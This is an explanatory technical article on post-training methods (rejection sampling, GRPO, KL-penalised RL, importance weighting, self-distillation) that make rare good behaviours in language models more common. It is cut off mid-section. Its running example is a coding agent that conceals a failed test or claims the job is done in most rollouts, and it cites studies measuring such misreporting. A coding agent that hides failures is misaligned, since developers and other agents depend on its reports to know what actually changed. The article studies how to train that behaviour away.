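# Training language models on rare good behaviours by reweighting their own sampled outputs

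## The problem of a good behaviour that a model shows only rarely

Reweighting a language model's own outputs trains it to do more often something it already does occasionally, such as refusing a harmful request or admitting that a test failed. A developer samples many answers to a prompt, scores them, and adjusts the model to make the better answers more likely. "Reweighting" means that some answers influence the adjustment more than others. Nobody has to write the good answers in advance, but the model has to produce at least a few of them, and much of the theory and most of the practical difficulty come from that requirement.

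The idea fits a common view of post-training, the stages that follow a model's initial training on a large body of text. The RLHF Book, an online textbook, describes post-training as "amplifying valuable behaviors in the base model". Reweighting does this almost literally, since it gives more weight in training to good outputs the model already produces.

### How a language model writes an answer

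A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of one. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until an end marker comes up. The standard term for this loop is autoregressive generation, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 1* of a course based on the textbook. The random picking is called sampling. One complete output, including any reasoning and any actions such as running a command, is called a rollout.

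The probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. An output of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 has a probability of 0.02. Outputs can run to thousands of tokens, so any particular output is very unlikely. A behaviour can still be fairly likely, because its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the outputs that contain it. For example, a model can word "one test still fails" in many ways, and the outputs containing any of those wordings all count towards the probability of that behaviour.

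Researchers call a model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt. The definition includes the prompt because adding one sentence to it can make a rare behaviour common. The original prompt is the prompt as it will appear when the model is used, without any hints, instructions or reference answers that a developer might add during training.

### A coding agent that admits a failed test in 2% of its rollouts

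Suppose a prompt asks a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, to fix a bug and report back. The agent changes the code and runs the tests, and one test fails. In only 2 of 100 rollouts does the agent admit in its final report that the test failed. In the other 98, it leaves out the failure or says the job is done.

Admission is then a weakly supported behaviour, meaning its probability under the original prompt is small but not zero. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) defines the support of a distribution as the set of actions with positive probability. Language models give positive probability to practically every string of tokens, so this definition, applied strictly, excludes almost nothing. The practical question is whether the behaviour turns up within the number of rollouts a developer can run.

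Developers who practise "vibe coding" review little of the code itself. An agent's closing report is therefore their main account of what has changed, and other agents that resume the work later also depend on it, as *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out.

The 2% is a round number chosen for easy arithmetic, not a measurement. Actual agents do better or worse than this depending on what one counts. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build software over several stages, agents failed to notice earlier errors in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. They also usually dismissed a failing result from their own final tests. The 94.9% is more a measure of attention than of honesty, because an agent cannot admit an error it has not noticed.

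*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gives a milder picture. It tested 14 agent configurations on small repositories, each with a shortcut that made the job look finished. In 12 runs, most configurations never passed off the shortcut as a finished job; Codex and Gemini CLI did so twice. In real coding sessions, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of cases. This figure matches the running example only by coincidence, since it is the rate of the bad behaviour over all sessions, presumably including many with no failure to admit.

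### How many rollouts it takes

If each rollout shows the behaviour with probability p, it lacks the behaviour with probability 1 − p, and n independent rollouts all lack it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one good rollout is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

When "good" means "correct", researchers call this quantity pass@k, with k standing for the number of samples.

| Share of good rollouts (p) | Chance of at least one in 16 | Chance of at least one in 64 | Rollouts for even odds | Rollouts for a 95% chance |
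| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 81% | 99.9% | 7 | 29 |
| 2% | 28% | 73% | 35 | 149 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 6% | 693 | 2,995 |

At a rate of 2%, about 28% of 16-rollout batches contain at least one admission, and about six in seven of those contain exactly one. The other 72% of batches contain none for a scoring method to favour. At 0.1%, a developer needs 693 rollouts of the same prompt for a 50% chance of seeing an admission. For small p, the number of rollouts needed grows roughly as 1/p, so a behaviour that is 20 times rarer takes about 20 times as many rollouts to find.

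The same formula limits what a small test can rule out. If an agent hid failures in 2% of its runs, a set of twelve runs would contain no concealment 78% of the time, so the clean records in *Low-Cost Assays* are compatible with a modest rate of concealment.

Using a single probability p assumes that the behaviour is equally likely on every prompt. But a reported admission rate of 2% is usually an average over many prompts, and the rate can vary widely between them. If the agent admits failure 2% of the time on every prompt, then 16 rollouts on each of 1,000 prompts will give about 320 admissions, spread over some 276 prompts. If instead it always admits failure on 20 of the prompts and never on the other 980, the same number of rollouts will also give 320 admissions, but all on prompts where there is nothing left to improve. More sampling would not help with the other 980, where any gain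 would have to come from generalisation, meaning that training on some prompts changes behaviour on others.

### Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation

Training changes a model's parameters, the numbers from which it computes its probabilities. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of each token in a fixed set of written outputs, given the tokens before it. A demonstration is an output that a person or another model wrote for this purpose. Developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the calculation, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 2*, so that the model learns to respond to prompts rather than write them.

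Reinforcement learning (RL) starts without a text to copy. The model samples rollouts, and a grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, scores them. The core of the update, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of the textbook, puts in mathematical form, comes to

change in parameters ∝ score × (direction that makes the output more likely).

A positive score raises the probability of an output, and a negative score lowers it. RL from human feedback usually adds a penalty for drifting too far from a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model.

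Distillation trains a student model on guidance from a teacher model. In off-policy distillation, the developer runs SFT on a fixed set of teacher outputs. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the outputs and the teacher scores each token. *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025) compares these two methods and RL to ways of learning chess. RL is like playing without a coach, since the player learns who won but not which move decided the game. Off-policy distillation is like watching a grandmaster, who makes excellent moves in positions that a novice rarely reaches. On-policy distillation is like playing one's own games while someone grades every move.

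The terms on-policy and off-policy describe where training text comes from. Song and Zheng use on-policy strictly, to mean text produced by the current version of the student. Rollouts from last week's version are stale, and rescoring them doesn't change that. According to the RLHF Book's *Definitions*, people who work on preference tuning often use the term more loosely, for any output of the same edition of the model, such as the checkpoint from just before that stage of training. The strict sense is the useful one for rare behaviours, and it takes into account the prompt as well as the model version. If the coding agent writes an admission because a developer added "report every failing test" to its prompt, that rollout is on-model, since the same model wrote it, but it is off-policy for the original prompt, under which the model would seldom have written it.

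Both distillation and the reference-model penalty need a number for how far apart two policies are. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)],

where the sum runs over all outputs y. It is zero when P and Q are identical, and its value depends on which of the two comes first. Suppose a teacher admits failed tests in 90% of its rollouts and a student in 2%, and count only two outcomes, admission and no admission. With natural logarithms, KL(teacher ‖ student), the forward direction, is about 3.2, while KL(student ‖ teacher), the reverse direction, is about 2.2. Now let the student's rate drop to 0.1%. The forward value climbs to 5.9 and the reverse value barely moves, to 2.3.

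Forward KL weights each outcome by how often the teacher produces it, so it keeps growing as the student becomes less likely to produce something the teacher produces often. Reverse KL weights each outcome by how often the student produces it, so it heavily penalises the student for outputs the teacher would not produce, but the admission that the student almost never makes adds very little to the sum.

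### Three choices that separate the methods

Methods for strengthening a rare behaviour differ in what produces the output, which prompt is used, and how the output is scored. Song and Zheng organise their survey of distillation similarly, by the states the student model visits, the information the supervision is based on, and the update that follows.

| Method | Who produces the output | Under which prompt | What scores it |
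| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT on demonstrations | A person or another model | Usually the original prompt | Nothing; all outputs count equally |
| Off-policy distillation | A teacher model | Usually the original prompt | Nothing; all outputs count equally |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | The model itself | The original prompt | A pass/fail test of the whole output |
| RL, for example GRPO, which compares rollouts of the same prompt | The current model | The original prompt | A grader's score for the whole output |
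| On-policy self-distillation | The current model | The original prompt | A copy of the model that sees extra context, token by token |
| Sampling under a changed prompt | The model itself | A prompt with a hint or instruction | Usually a test of the whole output |

For the coding agent, a developer can write a thousand admissions by hand, so the 2% rate no longer matters for collecting data. However, the model then trains on text that it might never have produced.

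Changing the prompt can do nearly as much. If an added instruction raised the admission rate to 50%, a batch of 16 rollouts would have only a 1 in 65,536 chance of containing no admissions. The behaviour would then have to generalise to prompts without the instruction.

The rarer the behaviour, the more the grader's mistakes matter. Suppose a grader recognises every real admission but also passes 1% of the bad rollouts. If the admission rate is 2%, about a third of the rollouts that pass are bad. If it is 0.1%, about ten in eleven are bad, and training on them would mostly reinforce whatever led the grader to pass them. For coding agents, *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* warns that an evaluator who credits a claimed accomplishment without checking the records rewards the report rather than the work, and that training on such feedback may reinforce false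 reports.

### Early history

Learning from one's own weighted attempts is older than language models. Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learning rule that Hinton had described in 1989. They showed that, in some circumstances, the rule is guaranteed to raise the average reward even when it changes the parameters by a large amount. Their proof mapped the rule onto expectation-maximisation, a statistical technique that alternates between weighting possible explanations of the data and refitting the model to the weighted data. Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, built on this to train robot arms. An arm tried motor commands with random noise added, and a formula turned each reward into a non-negative weight. A regression then fitted the controller to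 those commands, with the well-rewarded ones counting for more. The new parameters maximise Σ wᵢ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ), where wᵢ is the normalised weight of command aᵢ in situation sᵢ. With text in place of motor commands, the same formula describes SFT on a model's own rollouts, with a weight on each.

The other ideas came from two papers on language models. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) steered a model with a 4,600-word prompt of invented conversations with a polite, helpful assistant. They then trained the model to predict without the prompt what it had predicted with it, by minimising the forward KL divergence between the two, and named the technique context distillation. The training text came from a large corpus, not from the model's own rollouts. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) sampled written reasoning from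 the model for each problem, kept the reasoning that led to a correct answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and repeated the cycle. They pointed out that discarding the failures approximates RL with a reward of one for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one. This loop alone stopped making progress on problems the model never solved, so for those they supplied the answer as a hint. GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, got fewer than 1% of two-digit additions right when prompted with worked examples. After 16 rounds of STaR, its accuracy on sums of one to five digits was 89.5%.

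### Names

The literature has no single name for this family of methods, and the names in use overlap. Sampling and filtering followed by SFT is called rejection sampling, and related methods include STaR and expert iteration. Manning's *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter of the textbook's print edition, describes rejection sampling as widely used but poorly documented, with no canonical implementation. The name STaR also covers different procedures. According to *AdaSTaR* (2025), some later versions restart each round from the original model, as Zelikman and colleagues did, while others continue from the previous round's model.

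Methods in which a teacher scores tokens have many abbreviations. *Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* (2026) uses OPD for on-policy distillation in general, OPCD (on-policy context distillation) when the teacher sees extra context, and OPSD (on-policy self-distillation) when the teacher sees extra context and is also the same model as the student. Researchers call the extra context privileged because the student does not see it. Song and Zheng add SDFT, in which the self-teacher sees a demonstration, and SDPO, in which it sees feedback. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) places OPSD in the older tradition of learning using privileged information and lists context distillation among the related work.

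## Weighting whole outputs by a score

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, reward-weighted SFT and GRPO differ in how they turn a score into a weight on each sampled output. In all three, the weight on good outputs relative to the rest mainly determines how much more common a rare behaviour can become.

### The reweighted target and the odds rule

Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model answers prompt x with output y, and let w(x, y) be a weight of zero or more. Multiplying each probability by its weight, and dividing by the total so that the results sum to one, gives a new distribution:

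q(y|x) = π(y|x) w(x, y) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ π(y|x) w(x, y).

Z(x) is the average weight of the model's outputs for prompt x. The target distribution q is the policy that training would reach with unlimited samples and a perfectly flexible model.

Suppose every output that shows some behaviour has weight w₁ and every other output has weight w₀. If the model shows the behaviour with probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and the odds under the target are

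(w₁/w₀) × p/(1 − p).

The coding agent that admits a failed test in 2% of its rollouts has odds of 2 to 98, or about 0.02. Giving rollouts with an admission a weight of e³ (about 20) and all others a weight of 1 raises the odds to 0.41, a probability of 29%. Each further round with the same weights multiplies the odds by about 20 again, so three rounds would take a behaviour from 0.1% to 2%, then 29%, then 89%, provided the trained model matched the reweighted distribution each time.

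An output with zero probability stays at zero, whatever finite weight it gets. The formula does raise the probability of an admission that occurs once in a billion rollouts, but in practice developers almost certainly won't sample one to train on.

Giving every good output the same weight also leaves their relative proportions unchanged. If nine in ten of the agent's admissions use the same stock sentence, nine in ten will still use it in the target distribution.

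### Side effects and the covariance identity

Weights apply to whole outputs, so anything that tends to accompany a well-scored output becomes more common along with it. For any behaviour B, let 1_B equal 1 for outputs that show it and 0 for the rest. The rate of B under the target is the average of w × 1_B divided by the average of w. Subtracting the original rate gives

q(B) − π(B) = Cov(w, 1_B) / E[w],

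where Cov is the covariance and E the average, both over the original model's outputs. For admissions, the covariance is 0.374 and the mean weight 1.38. Their ratio is 0.27, which is the rise from 2% to 29%.

The identity also holds for behaviours that nobody scored. Suppose half of the admissions include an apology, compared with 5% of the other reports. Reweighting for admissions then raises the rate of apologies from 5.9% to 18%. It also raises the rate of any feature that leads a grader to give high scores by mistake.

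### Why a KL penalty produces this target

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty maximises

J = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π_θ ‖ π₀),

where r is the reward, π_θ the model in training, π₀ the frozen starting model and β the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that the best possible policy for this objective is

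π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

This is the reweighted target with w = exp(r/β). The proof takes a few lines, which *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out. The KL divergence is the average of log π_θ − log π₀, so J is the average of r − β log π_θ + β log π₀. The definition of π* makes r + β log π₀ equal to β log π* + β log Z. Substituting that in gives

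J = −β KL(π_θ ‖ π*) + β log Z.

The last term does not depend on the model being trained, so J rises only if the model moves closer to π*. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gets the same answer by setting the derivative with respect to each output's probability to zero.

With a reward of 1 for an admission and 0 otherwise, β = 1/3 gives the weight e³ and a target of 29%. The optimum is no higher because the KL penalty would then grow faster than the reward. An agent that admitted every failure would have a KL divergence of at least ln 50, or 3.9, from its starting point. Multiplied by β, that gives a penalty of at least 1.3, which exceeds the whole reward of 1. At 29%, the reward is 0.29 and the penalty is 0.18.

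A smaller β gives good outputs a larger weight. As β approaches zero, the target approaches the starting model's own good outputs in their original proportions. When β is exactly zero, the objective no longer preserves those proportions, and a model that repeats a single success scores as well as one that produces varied successes. Korbak and colleagues call this repetition distribution collapse, and they argue that the KL term, more than reward maximisation, explains why the usual recipe works. They read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. On this reading, a run can fail because the developer chose the wrong target or because training didn't get close to the right one. A run that never samples an admission fails in the second way, even if the developer chose the reward well.

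### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

The simplest weight is 1 for outputs that pass a test and 0 for the rest. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, describe the procedure, which they call RAFT, in three steps:

1. Sample n outputs for each prompt in a batch.
2. Score them and keep only those with the highest reward, normally the ones that pass.
3. Run SFT on the kept outputs, then repeat with the updated model.

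Since failures have weight zero, the odds rule gives a target success rate of 100%. A single cycle moves the model only part of the way there, because developers stop training long before the model fits the kept outputs perfectly.

*Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023) applied rejection sampling to mathematics problems and kept correct solutions that laid out the calculation differently, for instance in one equation or two. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that rejection sampling favours easy problems, since a model rarely solves hard ones within a limited number of attempts. With 16 rollouts each, a prompt with a 50% success rate contributes eight examples on average, while one with a 2% rate contributes 0.32. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* therefore uses an iterative version that prioritises collecting correct answers to difficult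 problems.

The method is simple but performs well. Xiong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and measured its average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks. RAFT raised accuracy from 23.6% to 52.3%, and GRPO raised it to 56.3%. A variant of RAFT that corrects for outputs sampled from a slightly older version of the model reached 56.1%. The RAFT methods learned faster than GRPO at first, but their outputs quickly became less varied and GRPO overtook them.

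### Reward-weighted SFT

A graded score can replace the pass/fail test. The developer samples outputs from the starting model, turns each reward rᵢ into a weight such as wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/β), and trains on the outputs as Peters and Schaal trained on motor commands, by minimising the loss

−Σ wᵢ log π_θ(yᵢ|x).

With many samples, minimising this loss is the same as minimising the forward divergence, KL(q ‖ π_θ), where q is the reweighted target. KL-penalised RL has the same target but minimises the reverse divergence, KL(π_θ ‖ q). A perfectly flexible model would reach q with either loss, but a real model usually can't match q exactly, and the forward divergence more heavily penalises giving too little probability to outputs that are likely under q.

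Normalising the weights within a small batch distorts the target. If one of 16 rollouts is an admission, it carries 20/35, or 57%, of the total weight. If none is, all the weights are equal and the model trains only on reports that do not admit the failure, which makes admissions slightly rarer. Across all batches of 16 at a 2% admission rate, the average share of weight on admissions is about 17%, compared with the target of 29%. A developer who wants the full 29% has to normalise the weights over a much larger pool.

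### GRPO

GRPO stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization. Once a grader has scored a group of rollouts for the same prompt, the program computes each rollout's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

The update then weights every token in the rollout by that advantage. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability outside a set range in one update.

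In a group of 16 outputs with one success, the mean score is 1/16 = 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242. The success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.0625)/0.242, or about +3.87, and each failure gets −0.0625/0.242, or about −0.26, so the 16 advantages sum to zero. (Code that divides by 15 instead of 16 when computing the variance gives +3.75 and −0.25.) *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) derives the general formulas for a success rate of p, which are √((1 − p)/p) for a success and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a failure. The pattern therefore reverses when success is common, and with 15 successes out of 16, the one failure gets about −3.87.

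A group with no successes gives no training signal, because every reward equals the group mean and every advantage is therefore zero. When the admission rate is 2%, this happens in 72% of groups of 16 outputs.

Leaving these groups out may still be better than training on them. Xiong and colleagues compared GRPO with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, using rewards of +1 and −1 without subtracting the mean. Here, training on an all-failure group lowers the probability of every output in it, and this harmed the model. They attribute most of GRPO's gain over REINFORCE to the fact that it implicitly omits such groups, and found that dividing by the standard deviation had little effect. A version of REINFORCE that drops all-failure and all-success groups reached 56.4%, level with GRPO.

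GRPO usually includes a KL penalty, and Mroueh worked out the target that results. Leaving aside a small constant that prevents division by zero, the starting model's odds of success are multiplied by

exp(1 / (β√(p(1 − p)))),

where p is the success rate of the policy that sampled the latest group. The weight is thus largest when success is very rare or very common. Take a starting rate of 2% and a heavy penalty, β = 1. Without the division by the standard deviation, the target would be 5%. GRPO's first target is 96%, but the weight shrinks as the success rate moves towards the middle, and repeated rounds settle near 20%. Mroueh proves that the final rate always exceeds the starting one, on the assumptions that the starting rate is above zero, that each round reaches its optimum, and that clipping plays no part.

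### How hard each objective pushes at 1%

A target describes where training would end, but for a rare behaviour the initial speed of training matters as much. A model with a single parameter θ is enough to compare initial speeds. Let p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) be the probability of the behaviour, so that θ is its log-odds. The derivative of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p).

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, showed that several popular methods amount to climbing some increasing function of p. Basic REINFORCE climbs p itself, the expected reward. GRPO climbs approximately 2 arcsin √p, because dividing the reward by its standard deviation divides the slope by √(p(1 − p)). Rejection sampling climbs approximately log p, provided the update averages over each prompt's successes. (The first update on a pooled set of successes, where prompts with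 more successes count for more, behaves like REINFORCE instead.) In the one-parameter model, the pushes on θ at p = 0.01 are:

- expected reward: p(1 − p) = 0.0099
- reward divided by its standard deviation: √(p(1 − p)) = 0.0995
- log-probability of success: 1 − p = 0.99

Each step down the list is about ten times stronger. For a single prompt, a developer could cancel the difference by changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The choice of objective matters when a batch mixes prompts with different success rates. A prompt with a 50% success rate gets 25 times the push of one with a 1% success rate under expected reward, five times under GRPO, and half under log-probability. The slope of log p is 1/p, and *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this factor as giving more weight to inputs on which success is rare.

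These figures assume exact knowledge of p, a perfect grader, one parameter that controls the behaviour directly, and no KL penalty or clipping. With a finite number of rollouts, both GRPO and the log objective lose much of their advantage:

| Success rate | Expected reward | GRPO, exact | GRPO, 16 rollouts | Log-probability, exact | Log-probability, 16 rollouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
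| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2% | 0.0196 | 0.14 | 0.071 | 0.98 | 0.27 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0995 | 0.037 | 0.99 | 0.147 |
| 0.1% | 0.0010 | 0.032 | 0.0039 | 0.999 | 0.016 |

The columns for 16 rollouts show the average push, counting groups with no success as zero. The average push from expected reward is the same for any number of rollouts, though it is noisier with a small group. For log-probability, *ANCORA* (2026) gives the correction as a factor of 1 − (1 − p)^N for N rollouts, which is the chance of at least one success. When successes are so rare that a group almost never contains two, all three pushes shrink in proportion to p, and the log objective is about 16 times as strong as expected reward and GRPO about 3.9 times. Weighting can strengthen the push from a success that has been sampled, but groups without a success still contribute nothing.

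Tajwar and colleagues (2026) show in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* exactly how the number of rollouts changes what the log method optimises. The gradient of log p is an infinite sum of the gradients of pass@k, each weighted by 1/k. Averaging over the successes among N rollouts gives, on average, the first N terms of that sum. Expected reward keeps only the first term, regardless of the number of rollouts. Davis and Recht describe how to get the whole sum by sampling until a fixed number of successes has come up. At a success rate of 1%, that takes 100 rollouts per success on average.

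It is less clear whether the extra push helps in practice. Tajwar and colleagues tested it on image classification, where the exact log objective can be computed. Expected-reward training made no meaningful progress from a low starting success rate, while averaging over successes closely followed exact training once there were enough samples. They also trained 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on about 50,000 mathematics prompts, with 16 rollouts per prompt. Their method matched or beat GRPO on all four benchmarks.

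*ANCORA*, however, reports no large or consistent gap between dividing by the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, though only from early runs without proper controls. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any of these functions to p itself, because they all have the same optimum with one prompt, and the best choice with several depends on the task. The case for the log objective is therefore strongest in batches where some prompts have low success rates but still occasionally produce a success.

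The one-parameter model also treats all good outputs as one outcome, but they compete with each other. Training reinforces common successes more often because the model samples them more often. Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, studied this in a toy model that represents reasoning as a path through a tree. Common paths solve most versions of a task, but some versions can be solved only by a rare path. They proved that, without a KL penalty, REINFORCE, RAFT, PPO (an older relative of GRPO) and GRPO all eventually drive the probability of rare valid paths towards zero. Adding the penalty or leaving out easy versions of the task helps to preserve these paths. They caution against applying the theorem directly to large models, although later experiments have measured a similar bias against rare solutions under GRPO.

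### Importance-weighted SFT

SFT on a filtered set has a further weakness. The set stays fixed while the model changes, so the examples reflect choices that an earlier policy made. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, start from the expected reward written in terms of old outputs:

J(θ) = E[(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)) × R(y)],

where π_ref is the policy that produced the outputs and R is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The ratio is an importance weight, the probability of an output under the policy of interest divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. The same kind of ratio can correct for outputs sampled under a changed prompt. For any positive number z, z ≥ 1 + log z. Applying this to the ratio shows that filtered SFT maximises a lower bound on the expected reward. The bound is tight at the start and loosens as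 the model moves away from π_ref.

Their remedy, iw-SFT, multiplies each kept example by an importance weight, which is the example's probability under a slightly delayed copy of the current model divided by its probability under the old policy. In their illustration, a model chooses between a left lever that succeeds half the time and a right lever that always succeeds. If the old policy chose at random, the successes contain two right pulls for every left pull, so a model trained with SFT pulls right two-thirds of the time and succeeds 5/6 of the time. With importance weights, right pulls gain weight as the model shifts towards them, which shifts it further, until it always pulls right. In terms of the odds rule, filtering doubles the odds of the right lever once, and the importance weights let the doubling repeat.

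The gain comes from choices that succeed only some of the time. The coding agent's closing report either admits the failure or leaves it out, so filtering already has a target of admitting it 100% of the time. The extra weights could matter for earlier choices, such as whether to rerun the tests, that make an admission more likely without guaranteeing it.

Qin and Springenberg used weighted SFT to train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 selected reasoning traces. The model scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 56.7% after ordinary SFT on the same data. That is a difference of three problems out of 30. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the scores were 64.1% and 60.6%. They used the starting Qwen model as a stand-in for π_ref because a Gemini model had written the traces and its probabilities were not available. The result is therefore encouraging for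 fine-tuning on another model's outputs, but is only indirect evidence about training a model on its own rare successes. Qin and Springenberg also clip the weights because large ratios make training unstable.

### Learning from failures with RIFT

Rejection sampling discards the model's failures, which are nearly all of its outputs when the behaviour is rare. *RIFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows why we cannot use them simply by giving them a negative weight in the SFT loss. The loss contains log π(y|x), which falls without limit as the output's probability approaches zero. The model can therefore keep lowering its loss by making a single bad output less and less likely, and the gradient with respect to that output's probability grows without bound.

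RIFT keeps log π for good outputs and replaces it with π for bad ones. This bounds the penalty term, and its gradient shrinks as the bad output becomes unlikely. But the probability of a whole output of thousands of tokens is close to zero from the start, so the strength of the penalty in practice depends on how the code scales it.

To test RIFT, Liu and colleagues sampled eight answers per mathematics problem, rewarded correct answers with +1 and wrong ones with −0.2, and trained three Qwen models on each of two datasets. RIFT beat rejection sampling in all six comparisons, by about 2 to 11 percentage points of average accuracy. The models' initial success rates on the training problems ranged from 33% to 85%, so these experiments did not test rare behaviours.

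At a 2% success rate, almost all of the outputs used to train with RIFT would be failures. Unlike GRPO, RIFT produces a training signal from a group with no successes, but that signal only lowers the probability of the outputs in the group. For the coding agent, the probability could shift to outputs that admit the failed test or to outputs that leave it out in some new way. Xiong and colleagues saw harm from all-failure groups, which is a reason for caution, although they used a different loss.

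### Weighting by distribution shift

Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Importance Weighting Can Help Large Language Models Self-Improve*, weight outputs by how typical they look. They argue that even a correct output can do harm in training if it is too unlike real data. Their model, Llama3-8B, wrote 15 answers to each question, and a majority vote took the place of a grader. For each remaining output they then computed

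w′ = (average loss on a small set of human-written examples) / (loss on the output),

where the loss measures how improbable the model finds the text. A ratio far from 1 in either direction counts as a large shift. They discarded the 20% of outputs with the largest shift and ran SFT on the rest.

Average accuracy over six datasets was 22.1% for the original model, 34.0% after training with majority voting alone, and 40.4% with the filter added. Using w′ directly as a weight in the loss gave only 34.2%. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to w′ being a crude estimate, which seems accurate enough to rank outputs but too noisy to weight them.

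Such a filter could remove a weakly supported behaviour that the developer wants to keep. An admission to which the model assigns very low probability has a high loss, and the filter may remove it if the human-written examples contain nothing like it. To keep admissions, the developer would need to include some among the examples.

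## Rescoring each token with the same model given extra context

Methods that weight whole outputs give every token in an output the same score, and GRPO provides no learning signal when every output in a group fails. On-policy self-distillation instead gives each token its own target, taken from a copy of the model that sees extra context. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) introduced the method as OPSD, using verified reasoning on mathematics problems as the extra context.

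### The procedure

Suppose the original prompt x asks for help with something harmful, and the privileged context c is an instruction to refuse such requests. One training step runs as follows:

1. The student samples a rollout y under x alone.
2. The teacher, a copy of the same model, processes x, c and the student's rollout. It generates no text of its own. At each position it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the student's tokens up to that point.
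3. The program computes the student's probabilities at the same positions, without c.
4. The update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, treating the rollout and the teacher's probabilities as fixed.

The updated student then samples new rollouts. With p_t for the student's distribution at position t and q_t for the teacher's, the loss is

L(θ) = E[(1/|y|) Σ D(q_t, p_t)],

p_t = π_θ(· | x, y_<t),  q_t = π(· | x, c, y_<t),

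where the sum runs over the positions in the rollout, y_<t stands for the tokens before position t, and D is a divergence. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, use KL(q_t ‖ p_t), from teacher to student. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, use KL(p_t ‖ q_t), from student to teacher. *Purified OPSD* (2026) uses a Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with a mixture of the two. Some developers freeze the teacher at the starting model. Others let it follow the student with a delay, which risks drift.

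Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* that if the teacher had the same prompt and settings as the student and no extra context, the two distributions would be identical and the loss would start at zero. The initial training signal therefore comes entirely from differences between the teacher and the student, and the extra context is not always the only difference. Most of the experiments use Qwen3 models, which can reason at length before answering (thinking mode) or answer directly, and many developers turn thinking mode on for the teacher and off for the student.

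### What the token log-ratios add up to

For each token in the rollout, take the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's. When both models have the same parameters, these logarithms add up to

log [π(y|x, c) / π(y|x)].

By Bayes' rule, this equals

log [P(c|x, y) / P(c|x)].

The sum is positive if the output makes the context more probable than it was given the prompt alone. Shen and colleagues identify this sum as the pointwise mutual information between output and context.

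Rearranging gives the link to whole-output weighting:

π(y|x, c) = π(y|x) P(c|x, y) / P(c|x).

This is the reweighted target with w = P(c|x, y) and Z = P(c|x). It is also the policy that KL-penalised reinforcement learning would reach with a reward of log P(c|x, y) and β = 1.

Suppose the instruction "report every failing test" raises the coding agent's admission rate from 2% to 90%. On average, an admission is then 45 times as likely with the instruction as without it, a log-ratio of 3.8. Other reports become about a tenth as likely, a log-ratio of −2.3. Admissions therefore get 441 times the weight of other reports, compared with about 20 times in the earlier example. This weight depends on how strongly the model responds to the instruction, and the developer does not choose it.

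### When the sum works as a reward

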